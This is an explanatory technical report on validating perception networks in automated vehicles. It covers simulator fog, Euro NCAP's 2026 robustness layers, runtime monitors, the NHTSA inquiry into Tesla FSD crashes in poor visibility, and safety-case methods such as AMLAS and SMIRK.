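CARLA's fog is simulated, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the simulator simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur a real camera would produce at speed. The names of settings can also be misleading. In Ghalan and colleagues' "low sun" condition on the arterial road, the surrounding terrain put the whole road in shadow, so a good result there doesn't show that the network can handle glare. They also had to fix the simulator's time step and turn off background texture loading to make laps repeatable.

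Comparing simulated failures with real ones gives some idea of how far to trust a simulator. Tian and colleagues found safety violations in Apollo in simulation, then reproduced more than 60% of them on a physical car. That is a good rate for a search tool, although up to 40% of its warnings may have been false alarms. This comparison also can't detect failures that happen on the road but never appear in the simulator, which are more dangerous than false alarms.

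ISO (2026) published the first international standard for judging such tools, ISO/PAS 34506, on 7 October 2026. It sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment, whether the driving system's outputs affect what happens next (closed loop) or not (open loop). According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the assessment covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can submit the results as part of their evidence under UN Regulation 185, which requires them to show their test environments are credible. An earlier ISO summary also mentions set-ups that connect the simulation to real hardware or a complete vehicle.

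The standard doesn't cover validating individual models, such as those for a camera or a lidar, so a qualified simulator could still contain a fog model that nobody has checked against real fog. The draft standard for classifying sensor models, ISO 11010-2, doesn't fill this gap because it leaves out specific sensor effects.

A developer could check whether simulated fog affects a network as real fog does by recording a stretch of road in real fog, recreating it in the simulator and running the same network on both. The comparison should focus on the outputs the vehicle uses, such as the distance at which the detector first finds a pedestrian and how long any later gaps in detection last. If the detector finds the pedestrian at 70 metres in simulation and at 50 in real fog, the simulator overstates the detection distance by 20 metres, however realistic its fog looks. The developer should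 repeat the comparison after retraining, because a new network may respond to different details in the image.

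## Testing the whole vehicle and monitoring it on the road

A track test of a complete car uses its real sensors, software and brakes, so the result doesn't depend on how well a simulator imitates fog. But a laboratory can stage only a few situations, and a carmaker that knows them in advance can tune the car to pass. Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to cars in Europe, changed its tests in January 2026 to make such tuning less worthwhile. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues, 2026) describes Euro NCAP's early research on the new tests, which found that some cars with high scores in the standard tests did much worse when testers put traffic cones along the road or parked a car beside it.

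The stars are a consumer rating, not an approval. *Euro NCAP* (2026), an article from the European Transport Safety Council, describes the scheme as voluntary. A manufacturer may sell an approved car that has a poor rating or none at all.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) defines a standard range for each scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, as a grid of car speeds and points of impact. The manufacturer predicts a colour for every cell. In the 60 km/h test against a stationary motorcycle, green means the car avoids the collision and red means it hits the motorcycle at more than 30 km/h. The laboratory then checks three to five randomly chosen cells. An extended range adds harder cases, such as higher speeds and smaller overlaps between the car and the target.

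A robustness layer is a change to one of these tests. Euro NCAP divides them into "decision and control" layers, which concern how the car reacts, and "perception" layers, which concern what it can detect.

| Layer | Change from the standard test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input (decision and control) | A person steers and controls the speed instead of a robot | Track test |
| Target movement (decision and control) | Slightly different speed, acceleration, starting position or heading | Track test |
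| Target type and appearance (perception) | For example, a lorry instead of a car, or different colours | Field data |
| Weather and dirt (perception) | Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | Field data |
| Low sun (perception) | Glare by day | Field data |
| Darkness (perception) | 1 lux in scenarios normally run by day | Field data; track test on request |
| Headlamp glare (perception) | A stationary car in the next lane with its lights on | Field data; track test on request |
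| Clutter and obstruction (perception) | Street furniture, bystanders or a different arrangement of parked cars | Field data; track test on request in most scenarios |

To test the effect of headlamp glare, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies an oncoming car with dipped headlights, placed 1.5 to 2.5 metres behind the pedestrian's path. In one of the clutter tests, a lamp post 23 centimetres thick stands just in front of that path.

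For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one decision-and-control layer, and the laboratory applies it to the standard-range tests. A pedestrian might walk 3 km/h faster than usual or start 25% closer to the point of impact. Depending on the layer, the car must either match its predicted result or just avoid a red one. A layer that fails in two pedestrian scenarios counts as failed in all pedestrian scenarios.

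The evidence for the perception layers is much weaker. Under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), the manufacturer describes how it validated the system on real roads and supplies at least three video clips of three to five seconds each for every combination of layer and road user that it claims. The template has spaces for detection and false-alarm rates, but the manufacturer may leave out figures it considers commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP sets no minimum rate. It accepts some loss of performance as long as the function remains available and the manufacturer can justify the loss.

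Three clips show that the car can detect a cyclist in fog, but they don't establish how often it does. If the encounters were chosen at random, three successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 63%. Because the manufacturer picks the clips, even that bound doesn't apply. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on manufacturers' data makes this part of the rating less than fully independent, and call it a transitional measure.

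The robustness layers also make up only about 10% of the score for frontal collisions. The standard range accounts for about 80% and the extended range for the other 10%. Ten layers apply when a pedestrian crosses from the near side, so each is worth about 1% of the score for that scenario. Rain, fog and dirt together make up one layer, so a manufacturer that claims nothing for any of them loses only about that 1%. Palao and colleagues accept that a car can still get a good rating with limited robustness, and expect the layers to count for more in later versions.

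### One camera and one radar on a test track

A rating for the whole car doesn't show whether the sensors or the braking logic caused a late stop. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues (2026) studied the sensors alone in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a joint project of the Spanish testing company IDIADA and Euro NCAP. They fitted one production camera and one long-range production radar to a saloon car, which robots drove towards dummy cars. The camera had its own detection software, so they measured the lens, the image sensor and the network together.

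Satellite receivers measured the target's true position relative to the car to within 2 centimetres. For each sensor output, the researchers took the reported object closest to that position and discarded it if the error exceeded both 5 metres and 15% of the true distance. The detection rate was the share of outputs that still had an object after this check.

The tolerance is so generous that, at 100 metres, an object reported 14 metres from its true position still counted as a detection. The study therefore also measured errors in position and speed, which matter more for a braking system that has to calculate the time to collision.

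Darkness had the largest effect of any layer tested. At night the camera detected the target much less often, and its estimates of distance and speed became less accurate. The radar was hardly affected, as expected, since it sends out its own signal instead of relying on ambient light.

When testers turned the target car at an angle, the camera also missed it more often between 100 and 150 metres and gave the wrong distance when it was nearer. The radar made larger errors in the target's sideways position. Euro NCAP classes heading as a decision-and-control layer, so changing it was not meant to make detection harder. Perez and colleagues conclude that perception and control can't be fully separated. This doesn't affect the rating, which covers the whole car, but it matters to developers because retuning the brakes won't correct a sensor's position error.

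In most tests with a car crossing from the side, neither sensor detected the target early enough for the researchers to judge the layers. The camera had a narrow field of view, and the radar was in the front grille, with no corner radars. A more robust network would not have helped, because the target was outside the area the sensors covered.

Perez and colleagues expect carmakers to meet most of the new requirements by adjusting control software rather than buying better sensors. That may be true of the layers they tested, apart from darkness, but they tested none of the weather layers, which they expect to affect perception significantly. They also used only one unit of each sensor. They excluded changes in appearance because a network trained on real cars and people might not recognise an altered dummy.

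### Monitoring perception while driving

Nobody chooses the conditions on the road in advance, so the car needs software, called a runtime monitor, to detect when they are too poor for its sensors. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) groups monitors by where they check for problems.

Some monitors examine the image before the perception network uses it. Ordinary image processing can find water drops on the lens or compare the image's noise and brightness with those of normal images. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. It reconstructs images badly when they differ from its training images, so a large reconstruction error triggers a warning. But the autoencoder and the perception network may have learned different features, so the error may be large on images the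 perception network handles well and small on images it gets wrong.

Other monitors use the activations of the detector's inner units, so internal measurements are useful during driving as well as in development. A simple version records which ReLU units are active (above zero) on the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces a different pattern. A sensitivity penalty could make such a monitor less effective, because units trained to react less to fog provide less evidence of it. A developer who uses both should retest the monitor on the penalised network.

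A monitor can also check the detector's output. An object that keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames suggests an error, because real objects don't behave that way. The detector's confidence is less useful, since networks often assign high confidence to wrong outputs. Comparing the output with a second camera or a lidar can reveal objects the detector missed, unless the same fog has affected both sensors.

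Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by whether it catches the detector's mistakes rather than whether it recognises unusual images, because an unfamiliar image isn't always dangerous. A detector may easily find a lorry in a colour absent from its training data, yet miss a pedestrian on an ordinary grey evening.

When the monitor raises an alarm, the car may be able to clean the lens or switch to another sensor. Otherwise, the usual responses are to hand control to the driver or to brake. According to the survey, a handover is hazardous when there is little time to react, and emergency braking can be unsafe on a motorway.

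Slowing down is often a better first response. In the earlier fog example, a car needed about 48 metres to stop from 70 km/h on a damp road. If fog prevents that car from reliably detecting obstacles more than 48 metres away, it should drive no faster than 70 km/h. To set such a limit, the monitor has to estimate how far away the car can still detect obstacles, which an alarm for unfamiliar images doesn't do.

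### Missed degradation and false alarms

A monitor's miss rate is the share of bad inputs it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good inputs it rejects. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of good inputs, then report how many bad ones it catches. This makes methods easy to compare, but a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a car that acts on every alarm. At 30 frames a second, the monitor would raise about 5,400 false alarms an hour.

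Because most frames are good, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose the detector fails on 100 of 10,000 frames, and the monitor catches 90 of those failures. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also rejects 495 good frames, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, or about 10 frames. Most alarms would then be correct, but the monitor might catch only 50 of the 100 failures.

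A monitor that waits for several bad frames in a row before raising an alarm avoids many isolated false alarms. But during a half-second wait, a car travelling at 108 km/h covers 15 metres. Waiting also doesn't prevent false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a dark tunnel in which the detector still works well.

The threshold should depend on the response. A car can slow slightly on weak evidence, because doing so needlessly does little harm. Stopping on a motorway needs much stronger evidence, because another vehicle may run into the car. Warnings need evidence of intermediate strength, because drivers will learn to ignore them if too many are false.

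The research gives no error rate that a carmaker could assume for its own monitor. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies use different tests and reach conflicting results. In an earlier study, Ferreira and others re-evaluated several methods and got unsatisfactory results, despite good figures in the original papers. A developer therefore has to measure both rates in the intended vehicle and conditions. It also helps to run the same driving scenarios with and without the monitor, to see how many crashes it prevents and how often it interrupts a safe journey.

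### Tesla crashes in reduced visibility

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows what can happen when a monitor fails to detect degraded conditions. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to supervise. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

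Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. The company began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and introduced a monitor to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

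A last-moment alert is of little use. In its tests of collision warnings, Euro NCAP assumes that a driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at about 4 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, such a driver needs about 130 metres to stop, so a warning about a stationary car has to come at least 4.7 seconds before impact. A driver who has been relying on FSD may well need longer.

Testing the detector alone could have shown that it loses vehicles in glare, and testing the monitor alone could have shown how often it fails to detect glare, but neither test includes a driver. The crash reports revealed both failures on the same journeys, along with their effect on the driver. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene.

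Tesla may have known about some of these weaknesses from its own work. In the letter, NHTSA requests the records behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The request doesn't establish that radar would have prevented the crashes. Perez and colleagues found that darkness barely affected their radar, but they didn't test it in fog or dust.

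Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or which cars had it.

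The July letter also covers the trade-off between misses and false alarms. NHTSA asks Tesla for the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the thresholds behind them. It asks whether changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce unnecessary braking caused the monitor to miss more cases of poor visibility, and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A quieter alert may make false alarms less annoying, but it also makes real ones easier to overlook.

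In the latest official step found, dated 6 August 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish its answer on false alarms. The March findings raise concerns but are not a formal determination that FSD has a safety defect, and the July letter still refers to an "alleged defect".

The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes. A failure rate for fog, glare or dust would also require the distance driven in those conditions, but the agency has asked for the distance driven with FSD each month without asking for that breakdown.

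Crash reports also leave out the times when the monitor missed poor visibility but no crash followed. Carmakers often store images from the road to retrain their networks, but if they keep only those the monitor flagged, they will never collect the ones it missed. They should also select recordings by other means, such as weather records or moments when the driver took over without an alert.

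## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A developer may have noise tests, certificates, track results and crash reports, each about a different part of the vehicle. A safety case connects them through claims, each of which rests on evidence or narrower claims and holds only under certain assumptions. For example, a claim that the detector works at dusk may rest on a test with added noise, under the assumption that this noise resembles the camera's own. Counter-evidence is any result that contradicts a claim or undermines an assumption, such as the detector doing much worse on a recording from a real evening than in the test.

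### Dividing a vehicle goal

Take the goal that a car travelling at 70 km/h does not hit a pedestrian standing in the road. As in the first section, the radar reports the pedestrian four seconds before impact, about 78 metres away, and the car stops in 30 metres on dry asphalt. That leaves 48 metres, or almost 2.5 seconds, to confirm that the object is a pedestrian. If the developer allows 2 seconds and keeps 9 metres in reserve, the goal divides into four claims:

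- Sensors: the radar reports the pedestrian at least four seconds before impact, and the camera's noise stays below a stated level.
- Network: at that noise level, the detector finds the pedestrian in enough frames.
- Fusion: the software combines the detections with the radar data and orders braking within 2 seconds of the radar's report.
- Control: the car stops within 30 metres of that order.

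The developer then uses test results to revise the goal. If the car needs 38 metres to stop on a damp road, the reserve shrinks from 9 metres to about 1, even though the network has not changed. The developer can lower the top speed or tighten the network's requirement by giving perception less time. If noise tests show that the detector needs 3 seconds at dusk, only 19 metres remain for braking, so the car must drive more slowly at dusk or not operate then.

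The safety case also needs to address how errors in one stage affect the next. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the effects of a camera misalignment like the one described earlier. The fusion software matches a pedestrian with the wrong lidar points, the tracker understates the uncertainty in the pedestrian's position, and the planner accepts a gap that is too small. The network and fusion claims should therefore cover both the position and the uncertainty passed to the next stage.

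### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the part of the safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each of which ends in a written argument:

1. Scoping: decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component has to meet.
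2. Requirements: translate them into something measurable. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger than the smallest box that fits the pedestrian.
3. Data: show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning: record and justify the choice of model and settings.
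5. Verification: have people independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both.
6. Deployment: test the component inside the system and monitor in service whether the assumptions still hold.

AMLAS assumes that the vehicle-level requirements are correct, which the vehicle's own safety case must justify. A developer could follow all six stages faultlessly and still have a dangerous car if the required detection distance is shorter than the car's stopping distance.

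Hawkins and colleagues are sceptical of certificates expressed in pixel values. They point out that a user learns little about rain from knowing that the answer for one image stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06. They require a written justification that the proven property represents the safety requirement. Of the certificates described earlier, those in the lane-keeping study by Ghalan and colleagues come closest to meeting this demand, because that study derived its steering limit from the width of the lane.

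The sixth stage includes a log of the errors the developer expects, both in the network's output and in the data it receives, so that the rest of the system can allow for them. In one example in the guidance, the system takes a majority vote over several frames because the network can't reach its required accuracy on every frame. Like a tracker, this helps only when the misses are scattered across frames.

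### SMIRK's requirements

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK and published the whole safety case, including the trained network and 185 gigabytes of data. The case consists of 34 documents and data sets, although SMIRK's only function is to brake for a single pedestrian on an otherwise empty country road. Its operational design domain is limited to clear days with the sun overhead and clean sensors.

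SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They considered needless emergency braking almost impossible for the driver to counteract. SMIRK's "safety cage", made up of the second network and the physical rules introduced in the first section, is therefore important. When the cage rejects a detection, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the situation to the driver.

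Under SMIRK's robustness requirements, the detector must find upright pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their pose, size or appearance. None of these requirements mentions noise, blur or fog. SMIRK's safety case could therefore show that the detector meets its requirements without supporting any claim about degraded sensors.

### SMIRK's results

For the final verification, Borg and colleagues used three simulated figures absent from the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The table shows the results for the detector with and without the part of the cage that rejects unfamiliar images.

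| Requirement as written | Detector alone | Detector with cage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-frame runs with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Within 80 metres, the cage reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the cage meets every requirement, but they apply a 3% limit to the fourth requirement, which allows only 1% as written. Under the written limits, the detector fails the third requirement without the cage and the fourth with it. An assessor would have to ask which limit the braking system needs.

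The average over the three figures hides a more serious problem. Of the 2,762 misses that the cage added, 2,546 involved the construction worker, and all 2,762 occurred within 50 metres. The cage was trained on figures in casual and business clothes, so it may have treated his clothing as unfamiliar. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one mistake by the cage can cancel braking for the rest of the encounter.

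Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in closed loop. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios so that every pair of settings, such as a child and a high car speed, occurred at least once. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car had slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second by the time it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second.

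Both runs met the test criterion because SMIRK started to brake, but they are evidence against a claim that the vehicle avoids hitting the pedestrian. The second collision particularly needs explaining, because a car braking at 9 metres per second squared stops from that speed in about 14 metres. It should have slowed considerably even with the pedestrian approaching.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The simulator offers little variety, every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the cage is so unreliable within 10 metres that they switched off its check for unfamiliar images there. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. An early version of the cage examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not pick out objects such as cones. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, which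 helps prevent needless braking but removes a possible way of detecting that SMIRK has left its domain.

### An argument for camera noise

Suppose a developer wants to extend a system like SMIRK to dusk. The vehicle claim might be that camera noise does not cause a car travelling at up to 70 km/h to hit a standing pedestrian, as long as light from the pedestrian frees at least 100 electrons in each sensor element that the pedestrian's image covers. At that minimum, with a read noise of 5 electrons, the EMVA formula gives noise of about 11% of the signal. The table lists four pieces of evidence, with invented results.

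| Evidence | What it supports | Assumption linking it to the vehicle claim | What would defeat the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption test: timely detection in all of 1,000 independent encounters with added noise | Late detection in fewer than 0.3% of encounters, with 95% confidence | The added noise matches that of production cameras, and the encounters represent the domain | Another batch of cameras is noisier, or its noise persists from frame to frame |
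| Certificate: on 200 images, each with one noise pattern, no strength from zero to full hides the pedestrian | No failures between the tested strengths on those images | Other images and noise patterns give similar results, and the car runs the same network | A new pattern causes a miss, or the car's hardware rounds differently |
| Unit-sensitivity record: early layers react no more strongly than in the last release | The developer checked for a regression and found none in those layers | Weaker reactions in those layers go with fewer missed pedestrians | The scores improve but the detector misses more pedestrians |
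| Closed-loop test: no collision in 300 independent simulated approaches with noise | Collisions in fewer than 1% of such approaches, with 95% confidence | Simulated noise and brakes behave like real ones, and the approaches represent the domain | On a test track at dusk, the car brakes later than in simulation |

The certificate covers only the line from the clean image to the noisy one because the norm balls that current methods can certify are too small to contain ordinary camera noise. Even certifying this line may be too difficult for a full-size detector. Borg and colleagues relied on testing because they considered formal methods too immature for their network, which has about 7.5 million parameters. Without the certificate, the developer can test more noise strengths but cannot rule out a failure between them.

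The unit-sensitivity record contributes least. Removing it would hardly change the support for the vehicle claim, because the corruption test measures missed pedestrians directly. The record belongs with the evidence about the development process.

The corruption test and the closed-loop test may use the same noise model, in which case they are not independent evidence. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous weakness. If the misses are independent, the chance that both tests miss it is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the noise model hides the weakness from both tests, that chance rises to about 5%. Recordings from several production cameras at dusk would therefore strengthen the safety case more than another thousand simulated runs with the same noise model.

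A track test can also show that the goal was divided wrongly. If noise delays the braking order by half a second beyond the 2-second allowance, the car travels almost 10 metres further, which is more than the reserve.

### Approving the network or the vehicle

Suppliers have good reasons to want a perception network approved on its own. The same network may go into a dozen car models, and repeating every noise test for each would be expensive. The supplier also holds the weights and training data, which it may not want to share with a carmaker that buys from its competitors. A certificate for a fixed set of weights and inputs is valid in any car where the network computes the same function.

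The case for judging only the complete vehicle starts from the fact that the performance a network needs depends on how the vehicle uses its output. Suppose a network reliably detects pedestrians at 60 metres. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 75 metres from 90 km/h. The same evidence is therefore ample at the lower speed but insufficient at the higher one. A different lens or mounting height would also change the detection range.

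The risk rating can also differ between vehicles. Borg and colleagues counted on a driver to brake when SMIRK misses a pedestrian. Pavlitska and colleagues assessed the risks of five kinds of network limitation in more automated cars. They gave lack of robustness the worst controllability rating because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. Their robustness hazard concerns deliberately crafted inputs, so a developer would have to assess camera noise separately. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, and they do not quantify how a network's failure spreads through the vehicle.

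In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues propose 50 audit requirements, some for the whole system and others for its AI part. The team came from the supplier ZF, Germany's information security office and a TÜV testing company. For example, a limit on the worst-case error applies to the whole system, while a requirement to explain the network's decisions applies to the AI part. They tested three of the requirements on a traffic-sign recognition system, which is too few to show that the full set works. *Reliability assessment and safety arguments for machine learning* (2022) offers templates for probabilistic claims about a component. A carmaker could reuse such a probability only if its vehicles meet a similar mix of situations.

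The case for basing approval on the whole vehicle is stronger, but carmakers can still use the supplier's evidence. A supplier could state the conditions under which its results hold, such as the lens, noise level, frame rate and processor. The carmaker would then show that its vehicle meets those conditions, and the authority would approve the vehicle. ISO 26262 already has a similar arrangement for ordinary components, called a "safety element out of context".

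### Who audits, and with what access

Audits differ in how independent they are and in what they examine. For SMIRK, one project partner led the development of the network and another led its verification, but this was not an outside audit. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for components that pose more danger. The French metrology laboratory LNE has a quality standard for machine-learning processes, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). An audit of that kind examines how a company works, so someone else still has to examine the vehicle.

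The access an auditor needs depends on the type of evidence. For a corruption test, the auditor only needs to run the network on images they choose, without seeing the weights. Checking a formal certificate requires the weights and the exact structure of the network. Checking a unit-sensitivity record requires the inner activations and a list of the perturbations used in training. To repeat a closed-loop test, the auditor needs the complete software in a simulator or a car.

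An auditor needs access to the training data to confirm that they are independent of the test data, which is one of the requirements that Alagarswamy and colleagues tried out. If images of the same pedestrian on the same evening appear in both sets, the detector's score will be too high. A supplier that refuses to hand over its data or weights could let the auditor inspect them on its premises. It could also provide a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that the auditor can later confirm that the car runs the audited network.

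### After retraining or a sensor change

AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update to the component. Depending on what has changed, the earlier evidence may also be out of date. For the camera-noise argument, a developer would need to repeat at least the following:

| Change | Noise measurement | Corruption test | Certificate | Unit-sensitivity record | Closed-loop test |
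|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Keep | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| New image sensor | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat with new images and noise | Repeat | Repeat after recalibrating fusion |
| New brakes | Keep | Keep if the time allowance is unchanged | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| Domain extended to night | Repeat in lower light | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

If a car gets a new image sensor but keeps the same network weights, the old certificate remains mathematically correct, but it covers images the car no longer produces. A retrained network needs new certificates even if its accuracy is unchanged, as Le and Cao's results showed.

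Companies can fall behind with this work. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 engineers, managers and researchers between March and June 2025. Interviewees described network and sensor updates that arrive faster than teams can revise the requirements and repeat the validation. For example, a team may skip or postpone recalibrating the fusion software after a sensor upgrade. Saeeda and Abraham call this backlog "requirements debt". Their study shows how the debt can arise but does not measure how common it is or determine whether it has caused accidents.

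They recommend that developers keep a register of overdue checks and update safety cases with each retraining cycle. The register will protect people only if each entry names the claim it affects, so that a missing dusk test blocks the release of software for driving at dusk. One machine-learning engineer told them that a new version may do worse in one respect if it improves in a more important one. A safety case restricts such trades. If it sets a separate detection limit for dusk, finding more pedestrians at noon can't make up for missing more of them at dusk.
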